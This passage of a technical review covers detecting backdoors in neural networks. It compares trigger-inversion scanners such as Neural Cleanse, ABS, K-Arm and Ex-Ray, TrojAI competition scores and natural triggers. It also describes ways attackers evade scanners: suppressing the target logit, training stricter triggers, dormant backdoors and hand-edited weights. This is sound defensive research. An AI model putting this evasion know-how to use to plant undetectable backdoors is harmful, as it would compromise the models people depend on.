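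Liu and colleagues say that attackers can inject backdoors "through training or by transforming inner neuron weights", but they did not test ABS on hand-edited backdoors. They tested it on 170 networks they had poisoned themselves and seven from other studies. One of the seven came from the Neural Cleanse study and three from BadNets, all with backdoors learned from poisoned data. The other three, two face recognizers and an age classifier, came from the earlier Trojaning attack, developed by largely the same team.

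That attack includes partial retraining on triggered inputs. For all three networks, ABS reconstructed triggers that worked on every test image. This is encouraging for defending against attacks that start from a finished model, but it is weak evidence about edits made without any retraining, and three networks is a small sample. Liu and colleagues mention a 2018 proposal by Zou and colleagues to manipulate weights directly, but they set it aside because it had only been tried on small synthetic models.

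### Why searching every class is costly

Searching every class and every pair of source and target classes takes N² searches for a network with N classes, or 529 for a network with 23. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning one 23-class network in 15 hours.

The faster version of Neural Cleanse saves time by dropping unpromising classes early, but Shen and colleagues found that this often drops the wrong ones. In one network with 14 classes, the trigger for the true target was still larger than most of the others after 10 steps, so that class was discarded. ABS can make the same kind of mistake with neurons, because it follows up only the 10 ranked highest. In another network, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th.

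### Spending time where triggers shrink

K-Arm never permanently discards a candidate once its search has begun. Shen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. In K-Arm, each "arm" is a search for a trigger that moves inputs into one class, or from one class into another.

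The searches themselves use the Neural Cleanse objective. One round on an arm ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the clean images, or gives up after 10 passes through them. Every arm gets two rounds as a warm-up. After that, K-Arm gives each round to a single arm, usually the one with the highest score:

score = (first trigger size − current size) / time spent + β / current size

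The first term rewards triggers that have been shrinking quickly, and the second rewards triggers that are already small, with β set to 100,000. The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, which would penalize shrinking, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear. The rate of shrinkage matters most early on, when triggers are large, and size becomes the main factor as the searches slow down.

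Here is an invented example with three classes, where C has the backdoor and each warm-up took 20 seconds.

| Class | First trigger size | Size after warm-up | Shrinkage per second | 100,000 / size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 2,600 | 20 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5 | 52.6 | 57.6 |
| C | 8,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 16.7 | 116.7 |

K-Arm picks C because its trigger is shrinking fastest, whereas a shortcut that kept only the two smallest triggers would drop it. If the next few rounds shrink C's trigger to 250, after 80 seconds in total, its score is 7,750 / 80 + 100,000 / 250, or about 497, which is still the highest. K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest trigger ends up below a fixed cutoff. Shen and colleagues set the cutoff at 300 for the competition networks, so a final size of 250 for C would lead K-Arm to report a backdoor.

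Now suppose C had a bad start and its trigger shrank only from 8,000 to 7,900. Its score would be about 18. The scores of A and B can't fall below 38.5 and 52.6, even if their triggers never shrink again, because the size term doesn't decline with time. A scheduler that always picked the highest score would never return to C.

This is why K-Arm ignores the scores in 30% of rounds and picks an arm at random, which gives each of the three classes at least a 10% chance in every round. Over 20 rounds, C would have an 88% chance of being picked at random at least once. The protection is much weaker with many arms. With 529 arms, the chance of picking a given arm at random is about 1 in 1,800 per round.

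### Two additions: pre-screening and symmetry

Even the warm-up is slow with hundreds of arms, so Shen and colleagues added a quick screening step before it. For backdoors that affect every input, this step keeps a class only if its logit is among the top 25% on at least 65% of the clean images. In a network with 1,000 classes, this can leave as few as 20 to search.

The K-Arm paper justifies this test by the effect of training on poisoned data. The network also learns some association between the target class and the ordinary content of the relabeled images, so the target's logit tends to be somewhat high even when no trigger is present. An attacker who edits the weights without training on relabeled images has no obvious reason to create this association. If the target's logit is unremarkable on clean images, K-Arm drops the class before searching for a trigger.

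Shen and colleagues tested a poisoning attacker who keeps the target's logit low on clean images. Detection on their 10 test networks fell from 100% to 70%, and then to 40% as the attacker suppressed the logit more strongly. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%, so users might reject such a network. They did not test whether an attacker could avoid this loss of accuracy by editing the weights.

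The other addition deals with natural triggers. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch may make a model classify the first as the second, and a similarly small patch will probably do the reverse. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions for each suspicious pair of classes and favors pairs where one direction is much easier. Shen and colleagues apply this check only to backdoors with a particular source class, because they rarely saw natural triggers mistaken for backdoors that affect every input.

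### Accuracy and scanning time

The main test of K-Arm used 3,231 networks from the training sets of the first four IARPA competition rounds. The triggers in the backdoored networks were polygon-shaped patches. The table gives the share of networks each method classified correctly and its average time per network. Shen and colleagues did not use pre-screening or symmetry in round 1.

| Round | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm, scheduling only | K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry |
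|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72%, 624 s | 67%, 543 s | 90%, 276 s | not used |
| 2 | over 30,000 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 89%, 341 s |
| 3 | over 30,000 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 91%, 291 s |
| 4 | over 30,000 s | 79%, 525 s | 82%, 1,624 s | 89%, 204 s |

Reese and colleagues report 62–99% less scanning time than ABS and Neural Cleanse. The table shows reductions in about the same range for rounds 2 to 4, but a reduction of roughly half compared with either method in round 1.

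The scheduling rule accounts for most of K-Arm's speedup over Neural Cleanse. In the later rounds, K-Arm with scheduling alone was slower than ABS. Adding pre-screening made it faster than ABS, but the rationale for that step depends on poisoned training. A defender who turned it off to guard against hand-edited backdoors would lose much of the speed. Most of the accuracy gain in those rounds came from the symmetry check, which added 9 to 14 percentage points to K-Arm with pre-screening.

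Neural Cleanse did poorly in round 1 even though it ran the full search on every class. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the long search, which given enough time finds small natural triggers for clean classes and raises false alarms. They also followed the searches in 400 backdoored networks. After the warm-up, the true target had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of them, and by the end this rose to around 90%. In the remaining 10% or so, the true target never stood out.

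As with ABS, the tested attack closest to weight editing was the Trojaning attack, which partly retrains the network. Shen and colleagues mixed seven networks backdoored this way, each with 1,000 classes, with seven clean ones. K-Arm with pre-screening classified all 14 correctly in under 4 minutes per network. ABS also classified all 14 correctly but took about 80 minutes per network, while Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and got 71% right. Pre-screening evidently kept the target class in all seven backdoored networks, but the attack had retrained them on triggered inputs, which could have raised the target's logit. Shen and colleagues cite attacks that flip individual bits in a network's stored weights but did not test any.

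### The assumptions compared

Both methods use Neural Cleanse's division of a trigger into a mask and a pattern, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) points out. They differ in the other conditions the search needs to succeed.

| Assumption | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | Keeps it: some working trigger is much smaller than any for a clean class | Relaxes it: the trigger must fit a limit the defender sets, and simple filters also count | Keeps it: some working trigger is smaller than a fixed cutoff |
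| Search | Keeps it: gradients lead from clean images to the trigger | Relaxes it: the search has a suspect neuron to aim at, but gradients must still lead there | Relaxes it slightly: a search that starts badly can get more time later |
| Outlier | Keeps it: the target's mask is unusually small for that network | Changes it: the trigger's success rate is unusually high compared with triggers from random neurons | Changes it: the fixed cutoff replaces the comparison between classes |
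| Added | None | One neuron, or very few, can reveal the backdoor | The target's trigger keeps shrinking after others stall; natural triggers work in both directions; with pre-screening, the target's logit is high even on clean images |

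## How often the searches find backdoors trained from poisoned data

Most of the detection rates so far come from the methods' own developers, who already knew which of their test networks had backdoors. TrojAI, the IARPA program on backdoors, ran stricter tests, in which a separate team trained the networks and hid some of them from the researchers building detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, this team produced 19,264 models for many tasks, and about half of the models had backdoors.

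### Hidden networks and two kinds of score

Each round of the competition covered one kind of task, such as image classification. The test team published a training set of networks, with the answers, for competitors to use in developing and tuning their detectors. It kept back a test set and a holdout set. Competitors submitted finished programs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on the test set without internet access. Competitors never saw the test networks, so they could not help a detector by inspecting them.

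Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which might have let them fit their programs to the test set by trial and error. To check for this, the test team compared several teams' round 4 scores on the test set and the holdout set, and the test set scores were not much better. But scores on the published networks were often better than on the hidden ones. The K-Arm results in the previous section came from published networks, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

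A detector estimates the probability that each network has a backdoor. One score for these estimates, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The other score, cross-entropy, measures error and is highest for confident mistakes. An estimate of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 if the network has a backdoor and 2.30 if it is clean.

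A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the target for the early rounds was about half that. Teams spent so much effort adjusting their probabilities to improve this score that the program eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

### Scores on image classifiers

The table gives the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for image classification, with ROC-AUC first and cross-entropy in parentheses. Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington led the teams.

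| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 0.91 (0.30) | not listed | not listed |
| 2 (August 2020) | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| 3 (December 2020) | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| 4 (February 2021) | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 (0.48) | not listed |

The best teams scored about 0.9, while Indiana scored 0.61 to 0.71 in the same rounds. The cross-entropy of Indiana's detector in round 2 was about nine times that of a detector that always answers 0.5, so it must have given some wrong answers with very high confidence. The results are listed by team, not by method, so the gap can't be attributed to a particular algorithm. The gap does show that trigger inversion can work well or badly depending on who builds the detector.

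These scores are from 2020 to 2022, although Reese and colleagues published their report in January 2026. The scores also overrepresent rounds in which inversion did well. The full list of results, which includes text and other tasks, covers 17 of about 25 detection rounds, and Reese and colleagues report acceptable results in "more than half" of the rounds.

A detector tuned for one round could also do poorly on another. SRI's entries for round 4 did well on that round's networks but not on those from rounds 2 and 3. Entries from the team that included Purdue did better on those earlier rounds, with good results on round 2 and somewhat reasonable ones on round 3.

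NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page documents the first round, in which the networks classified invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. The triggers were single-color polygons with 3 to 12 sides, covering roughly 6% or 20% of the sign. A software bug left two of the 100 test networks labeled as poisoned even though they had no trigger. If NIST counted them, a perfect detector would have scored about 0.98.

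The test team poisoned about 10% or about 50% of the images in the target class. NIST found no clear relationship between cross-entropy and the share of images poisoned, the trigger size or the network design. But *Pick your Poison* reports that attackers who poison fewer images are harder to detect, though their backdoors are easier to remove. The two findings may be compatible, because even 10% of a class is a lot. According to the same paper, 400 poisoned examples out of 400 million were enough to put a backdoor in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web.

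### All the scored backdoors came from training

For the image rounds, the test team poisoned the training data, training some networks from scratch and fine-tuning others. For agents that act in simulated worlds, it changed the rewards during training, and for language models it used fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues discuss direct weight editing only as published research on language models and don't connect it with any round. The scores therefore apply only to trained backdoors, and a detector could score 0.9 and still miss every hand-edited one.

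Reese and colleagues also list limits of trigger inversion that apply to trained backdoors. The method assumes a consistent trigger that is small in terms of the network's internal features, and it often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class or when a trigger looks like ordinary data.

### Small triggers in clean networks

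Many detectors still rely on Neural Cleanse's assumption that clean classes have no triggers as small as a backdoored class's. According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most detectors that examine finished classifiers compute a statistic for each class and raise an alarm when one class is a significant outlier.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They searched for a patch that would make an ordinary ImageNet classifier, downloaded from the official website of the software library PyTorch, assign every image to one class. The patch they found was about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and it worked on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. For comparison, they show a poisoned ImageNet network whose planted trigger covers 4.6% of the image.

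Natural triggers can exist because a small patch may add enough to one class's logit to outweigh the rest of the image. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to network design and the training procedure.

Natural triggers that work on a single source class are even easier to find. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean network with two classes of sign that are both blue octagons and differ only in a small central symbol. ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol. A 25×25 patch that looked like a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

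Raising the size limit in ABS causes many more false alarms. The polygon triggers in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues found that ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks when the limit was set at 3,200 pixels to fit the largest triggers.

Having few clean images makes this worse. Round 4 provided only 2 to 5, down from 10 to 20 in the two previous rounds. With only two test images, a patch that works on half of all images has a 25% chance of working on both, so a search that tries many patches will easily find one that seems perfect.

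The test team began training networks against adversarial examples in round 3, but this helped only partly, as ABS still raised many false alarms, though fewer than in round 2. The team later looked for clean networks that at least half of the competitors' best detectors had misjudged. Reese and colleagues report 7 of 50 in round 1, 2 of 72 in round 2, 11 of 144 in round 3 and 6 of 144 in round 4. In round 4, these networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones. The cause is unclear, and the team had not confirmed that the networks contained natural triggers.

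Researchers disagree about whether finding a natural trigger is a mistake. Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. They found 315 such weaknesses, of many types, in 56 normally trained models, while existing scanners found at most 65. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) treats natural triggers as a security problem in models that analyze code.

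Liu and colleagues, many from the same Purdue group, argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for natural triggers, and that scanners should avoid reporting them as planted. How a scanner should treat natural triggers depends on whether the user wants to know if the model is safe or if someone has tampered with it. TrojAI's detection scores measure how well scanners detect tampering, so an untampered network with an exploitable weakness still counts as clean.

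### Separating natural triggers from planted ones

Liu and colleagues propose Ex-Ray, which checks triggers that another scanner has found. They assume that a natural trigger works by adding the features that normally distinguish the target class, while a planted trigger mostly works through other features. Reese and colleagues give the example of two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose, so swapping their noses turns each into the other. If a trigger makes a network classify Alex as Brian by acting on the neurons that respond to noses, it is probably natural.

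Ex-Ray first searches for the smallest set of neurons in a late layer that separates the source class from the target class. Copying these neurons' activations from target images into source images must change the prediction to the target class, and copying in the other direction must change it to the source class. Ex-Ray then repeats the search with clean source images and the same images carrying the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. The whole check takes about 12 seconds per trigger.

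The table shows what Ex-Ray added to ABS on published TrojAI networks, for polygon triggers.

| Round | ABS: backdoors found | ABS: clean networks flagged | ABS: accuracy | With Ex-Ray: backdoors found | With Ex-Ray: clean networks flagged | With Ex-Ray: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 71% | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 | 88% |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 70% | 200 of 252 | 46 of 504 | 87% |
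| 4 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 44% | 105 of 143 | 53 of 504 | 86% |

Liu and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray to ABS raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points across all their tests on TrojAI and ImageNet networks, including those with photo filters as triggers. ABS alone could have done better than these tests suggest, because the researchers set a generous limit on trigger size so that ABS would miss few backdoors and Ex-Ray would have plenty of natural triggers to remove.

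Most of the networks were clean, so calling every network clean would have been right 67% of the time in rounds 2 and 3, and 78% of the time in round 4. ABS alone was less accurate than that in round 4, and ABS with Ex-Ray, at 86%, was modestly more accurate.

The hidden test sets give a fairer comparison, since Liu and colleagues first tuned the combined detector on the published networks. ABS alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 in rounds 2, 3 and 4. Adding Ex-Ray raised the scores to 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, close to Purdue's best in those rounds. At least for this detector, scores of about 0.9 depended on filtering out natural triggers as well as finding planted ones.

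On round 2 networks with polygon triggers, Ex-Ray raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy from 48% to 73%. It cut false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean networks, but it also reduced the number of backdoors found from 180 to 127, about half of those present. Ex-Ray can only discard triggers, so it can't recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed.

When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. In round 2, ABS with Ex-Ray found 72% of the backdoors and flagged 3.4% of the clean networks. If 1 in 100 models that a company downloads had a backdoor, only about 17% of the models it flagged at those rates would be backdoored.

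Ex-Ray can also mistake a planted trigger for a natural feature, or the reverse. In one network, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. The planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural feature and discarded it. In a clean network with two nearly identical signs, almost any small disturbance could change the prediction, so the trigger that ABS found didn't resemble either class and Ex-Ray failed to discard it. An attacker could presumably cause the first error on purpose by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

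### Searches that settle on the wrong trigger

Natural triggers can also make a search miss a real backdoor. In one case, Neural Cleanse found what was probably an airplane's wing instead of the planted yellow rectangle. *Pick your Poison* reports that Neural Cleanse easily gets stuck in such local minima, solutions that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists.

Results are similarly uneven for language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that several older searches recovered a one-word trigger for some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate but not for others.

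*Pick your Poison* addresses this problem by calibrating the search against a repaired copy of the suspect network. The defender makes the copy by retraining the network to represent images internally as differently as possible from the original, while still classifying a small set of trusted images correctly. This is meant to erase the backdoor but preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The defender then searches for input changes that affect the suspect network more than the copy. Natural triggers should affect both networks about equally, so they largely cancel out, while a planted trigger should affect only the suspect network.

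The repair step removed the backdoor from every poisoned network in the paper's tests, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by at most 2%. But if a repair failed to remove a backdoor, the original and repaired networks would both respond to the trigger, and comparing them could miss it.

On larger networks, both Neural Cleanse and the calibrated search detected backdoors but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. On smaller networks, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, its reconstruction was close to the original trigger.

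## Why poisoned training leaves triggers that a gradient search can find

A network can have a small trigger that no gradient search will find. A hypothetical network might compare 16 pixels with stored values and output the target class only if all 16 match exactly. Its trigger is as small as the 4×4 squares that Neural Cleanse reconstructs, but a pattern with 15 correct pixels has no more effect than one with none. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a search can't use it to get closer to the trigger. A real network's output changes continuously, so it could come close to this behavior but not match it exactly.

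Networks trained on poisoned data evidently don't usually work this way, since the best detectors in TrojAI scored about 0.9. The usual explanation is that patterns that only resemble the trigger also activate trained backdoors.

### What training teaches a network about its trigger

During poisoned training, the trigger appears on many different images, always with the same label. It is usually a simpler pattern than the objects in the images, and it predicts the label better than they do. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers choose strong, simple patterns because networks learn them easily and still recognize them in noisy images. The paper uses the term "fuzzy triggers" for patterns that differ from the original trigger but still activate the backdoor, and argues that most leading defenses succeed by finding one of these rather than the original.

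Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show how training creates a trigger detector in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a single neuron that chooses between two classes according to the sign of

f(x) = w·x + k(u·x)² + c

In Seddik and Seddik's model, the linear term w·x does the ordinary classification, and a squared term, weighted by k, measures how far the input lies along one direction, u. On clean data, training sets k to exactly zero. If an attacker adds a trigger to some examples of one class and relabels them, training gives k a nonzero value, and the squared term detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that best picks out the trigger. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was still 60% to 95% of the maximum.

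The squared term makes the backdoor easier to learn. For image statistics from handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class gave an attack success rate of 97% with the squared term and 15% without it.

The detector also responds gradually. A shift half as large as the trigger's produces a quarter of the response, so a partly correct trigger has some effect, which a gradient search needs. Because squaring removes the sign, a strong enough shift in the opposite direction also activates the detector, although the attacker never trained it to. Seddik and Seddik studied how much poison an attacker needs, not trigger searches, and a large network may behave differently from one neuron.

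### Triggers nobody intended

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested whether someone with only the finished network can make new triggers for it. They poisoned six ImageNet classifiers using three methods, with a 30×30 patch of random colors as the trigger.

For each network, the researchers built a smoothed version that removes noise from many noisy copies of an image and combines its predictions for them. They then computed large adversarial changes to a few test images. For an ordinary network, such changes look like random noise. For the smoothed versions of poisoned networks, the changes included blotches of color, often in the trigger's colors. A person either made a plain patch in a typical color from the blotches or cut a patch out of a blotch, then pasted it onto other images.

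The table compares the attack success rates of these patches, the original trigger, triggers from an automatic method called MESA, and pieces cut at random from the same adversarial images.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Original trigger | Patch made by a person | MESA | Random piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
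| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The new patches worked better than the attacker's own trigger in all six networks. In another test, Sun and colleagues used a black-and-white trigger that was hard to pick out because the network's task was to recognize pandas. Two noisy patches that looked nothing like it worked on 89% and 83% of images, compared with 76% for the original trigger.

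They also tested their method on 20 poisoned TrojAI networks from each of four rounds, without knowing the triggers and leaving out networks with filter triggers. On average, their patches worked on 99% of images in the practice round and 95%, 88% and 82% in rounds 1 to 3. In a user study on practice-round networks, five participants made patches with the method. These patches worked on 97% of images when tested on poisoned networks and 6% when tested on clean ones.

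Clean networks can have unintended triggers too, but Tao and colleagues needed an optimized search to find one that worked on most images. In the poisoned networks, a plain patch of roughly the right color could be enough.

The ImageNet tests may overstate this tolerance. In four of the six networks, the researchers retrained only the last layer. That layer can only reweight features the network already had, so anything that activates the same features might also activate the backdoor. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the patches also worked on the TrojAI networks, which another team had trained.

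The results are encouraging but indirect evidence for the search assumption. They show that many different patterns activate a trained backdoor, but people chose those patterns. MESA's triggers worked on only 36% to 65% of images, so an automatic search doesn't necessarily find the most effective ones. Hong and colleagues later repeated this test of tolerance on hand-edited networks.

### How quickly the output changes near a trigger

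In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measure a backdoor's tolerance for changes to its trigger. They take an image with the trigger and look for the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that changes the network's prediction. They call the average size of this change over many images the "trigger effective radius".

A large radius goes with a low rate of change, meaning that the network's output changes little per unit of change in the input near a triggered image. Suppose the prediction changes when the target class's probability falls from 100% to 50%. If each unit of input change lowers that probability by at most 5 percentage points, the radius is at least 10 units. If each unit can lower it by 50 points, the radius may be as small as 1 unit.

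A search that adjusts a single number between 0 and 100, with the trigger at 70, shows why this matters. The loss is 0 at the trigger and rises linearly on both sides until it levels off at 1.

- **Tolerant backdoor:** The loss levels off 20 units from the trigger, so the valley runs from 50 to 90. A random starting point has a 40% chance of landing in it, and ten random starts have a 99% chance of landing there at least once.
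- **Strict backdoor:** The loss levels off 1 unit from the trigger, so the valley runs from 69 to 71. One random start has a 2% chance, and ten have an 18% chance.

Outside the valley the loss is flat, so the search has no slope to follow. Even inside it, the search can overshoot. Gradient descent moves by the slope times a step setting, and the slope is 0.05 in the wide valley and 1 in the narrow one. With a setting of 10, the search moves by 0.5 in the wide valley but by 10 in the narrow one, so it jumps from 70.5 to 60.5, where the loss is flat, and stops. A setting of 0.1 avoids this, but the search then needs 4,000 steps to get from the edge of the wide valley to the trigger. The defender doesn't know in advance how wide the valley is.

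Zhu and colleagues prove that, for one-dimensional functions made of straight segments, a randomly started search is more likely to end up in the valley around the trigger when that valley is larger. They also prove that a search in many dimensions converges faster when the rate of change near the trigger is low. But the second proof assumes that the loss has no local minima, so it doesn't cover searches that get stuck in one, as Neural Cleanse often does.

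Zhu and colleagues compared ten published attacks on CIFAR-10, training ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each. Neural Cleanse generally did better on attacks with a larger radius, and radius accounted for 60% of the variation in its ROC-AUC. But ten attacks is a small sample, and they also differed in the form of the trigger. Some used patches, while others warped the image or blended a pattern into it, so part of the correlation may reflect trigger form rather than tolerance.

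Even an ordinary trained backdoor tolerates some changes much better than others. In one network with a patch trigger, the attack success rate was 91% after a slight change in brightness and 75% after a severe one. The rate was 70% after a slight change in contrast and 7% after a severe one.

### Task distance

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, takes a more general approach. It compares the task a backdoored network performs with the task a clean one performs, treating each as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. The task distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of pairs. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

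Reese and colleagues give a later version of the group's theorem, which limits the distance using four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(B) | The share of ordinary inputs that the trigger sends to the target class | A more tolerant trigger, which works on more inputs |
| β | How often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor task, relative to how often their clean originals occur in ordinary data | More poisoning, and side effects on inputs without the trigger |
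| κ | How many times more common the clean originals are than their triggered versions in ordinary data | A trigger that rarely occurs naturally |
| Δ | How much the two tasks' outputs differ on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1 | A larger change in the network's output |

The theorem applies when triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as in ordinary data (κβ ≥ 1). The distance is then at most β × Pr(B), apart from a correction that is small when poisoning is light. It is at most (1 − Δ) × Pr(B) / κ below this maximum.

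For example, if there are ten equally common classes and the trigger works on every image from the nine non-target classes, Pr(B) is 0.9. With β at 0.1, κ at 400 and Δ at 0.98, the upper and lower limits on the distance both round to 0.083. If the trigger works on only one class, Pr(B) falls to 0.1 and the distance to about 0.01. Δ barely affects the distance because the trigger is rare in ordinary data. The distance depends mostly on how many inputs the trigger works on and how often triggered inputs occur.

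According to Reese and colleagues, task distance determines how detectable a backdoor is, but the theorem concerns only the distance. Tang and colleagues prove a partial link between distance and detectability. For a fixed trigger and the lowest β that the theorem allows, a small distance means that backdoored and clean networks give similar outputs on triggered inputs. This doesn't imply that a large distance makes the trigger easy to find by gradient descent.

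Tang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 show the difference. For each of six attacks, they ran detectors on 200 backdoored and 200 clean networks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives each detector's accuracy and the task distance, which is scaled so that 1 is roughly the maximum for the amount of poisoning used. MNTD, one of the detectors, looks for inputs on which backdoored and clean networks give very different outputs.

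| Trained backdoor | Scaled task distance | K-Arm | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed pattern (BadNets) | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint waves across the image | 0.99 | 62% | 96% | 100% |
| Two ordinary images combined | 1.00 | 57% | 63% | 100% |
| A different trigger for each image | 1.00 | 80% | 59% | 98% |
| Internal features close to those of clean images | 0.67 | 80% | 60% | 86% |
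| Designed for a small task distance | 0.37 | 59% | 51% | 51% |

MNTD's accuracy follows the task distance closely, but K-Arm's doesn't. K-Arm did only slightly better than chance on the combined images, which had the largest distance. Tang and colleagues attribute K-Arm's weakest results to triggers that can affect the whole image, which its search for small triggers is likely to miss. A large distance therefore means there is something to detect, but a particular search may still miss it.

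### Trained backdoors that resist the search

All the networks in the table learned their backdoors in training, so training alone doesn't make a trigger easy to find. But the attacks used different triggers, which may explain most of K-Arm's failures. A better test keeps the trigger the same and changes only how strictly the network responds to it.

When Zhu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to have a higher rate of change around an ordinary patch trigger, Neural Cleanse's ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.55, close to chance. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, and it also shows that a trained backdoor can work without a low rate of change. (The paper's abstract describes the method as reducing the rate of change, but the analysis shows that the method raises it.)

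Overshooting can't be the only cause, because Neural Cleanse still scored about 0.55 with steps a tenth of the smallest usual size. Pixel, another trigger-inversion method, still worked on the same task, though its score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

Qiu and colleagues report that trained backdoors tied closely to their exact triggers evaded ABS and most of the other defenses they tested, with almost no loss of attack success or accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a trained backdoor that can stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, so a search before fine-tuning has little or no active trigger to find.

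Better searches can partly make up for this. Reese and colleagues report that several attacks on object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image, work only with a specific pattern. The ODSCAN method therefore limits its search to polygons. It was correct on 94% of 594 object detectors, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. This approach requires knowing the trigger's rough shape.

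In language models, the way the defender sets up the search can itself create local minima. Reese and colleagues' method starts with a smoother version of the problem and gradually sharpens it. Its detection accuracy was higher than that of four older methods, with maximum gains ranging from 12 to 43 percentage points across the four.

Poisoned training therefore often leaves triggers that a search can find, but it doesn't have to. Attackers have a practical reason to make triggers that tolerate some variation, since a sticker on a stop sign has to work in different light and from different angles. But defenders can't rely on this, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests the stricter backdoor held up about as well as the ordinary one under changes in brightness and image compression.

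A failed search is also weak evidence about how a backdoor was installed, because both trained and hand-edited backdoors can be strict or tolerant. If hand-edited backdoors are harder to find, it must be because of how the edits change the loss around the trigger, and only tests on edited networks can show that.

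## Triggers that are not small patches

A test on hand-edited networks is hard to interpret without knowing how much the trigger's form matters by itself, because either the edit or the form could make a search fail. Researchers have tried many forms of trigger on networks that learned their backdoors from poisoned data, where a hand edit can't be the cause.

### What one mask and one pattern can reproduce

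Neural Cleanse and K-Arm apply the same mask and pattern to every image, as does ABS except when it handles filters. A fixed mask and pattern can represent some non-patch triggers exactly but cannot represent others at all.

| Trigger | Effect on the image | Can one mask and pattern reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | Replaces a big block of pixels | Yes, with a mask as big as the patch |
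| Blended watermark | Mixes a second picture into every pixel | Yes, with a mask value between 0 and 1 at every pixel |
| Faint added pattern, such as waves or a chessboard | Adds or subtracts a small amount at each pixel | Approximately |
| Color filter | Recalculates every color | Only if the filter fades the image toward fixed colors |
| Warp | Moves parts of the image slightly | No |
| Reduced color depth | Rounds each color to one of a few levels | No |
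| Input-dependent trigger | Adds a different pattern to each image | No |

Large patches are fairly rare in research. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists the patch sizes used in earlier papers. Most cover 10% of the image or less, and the largest covers 25%.

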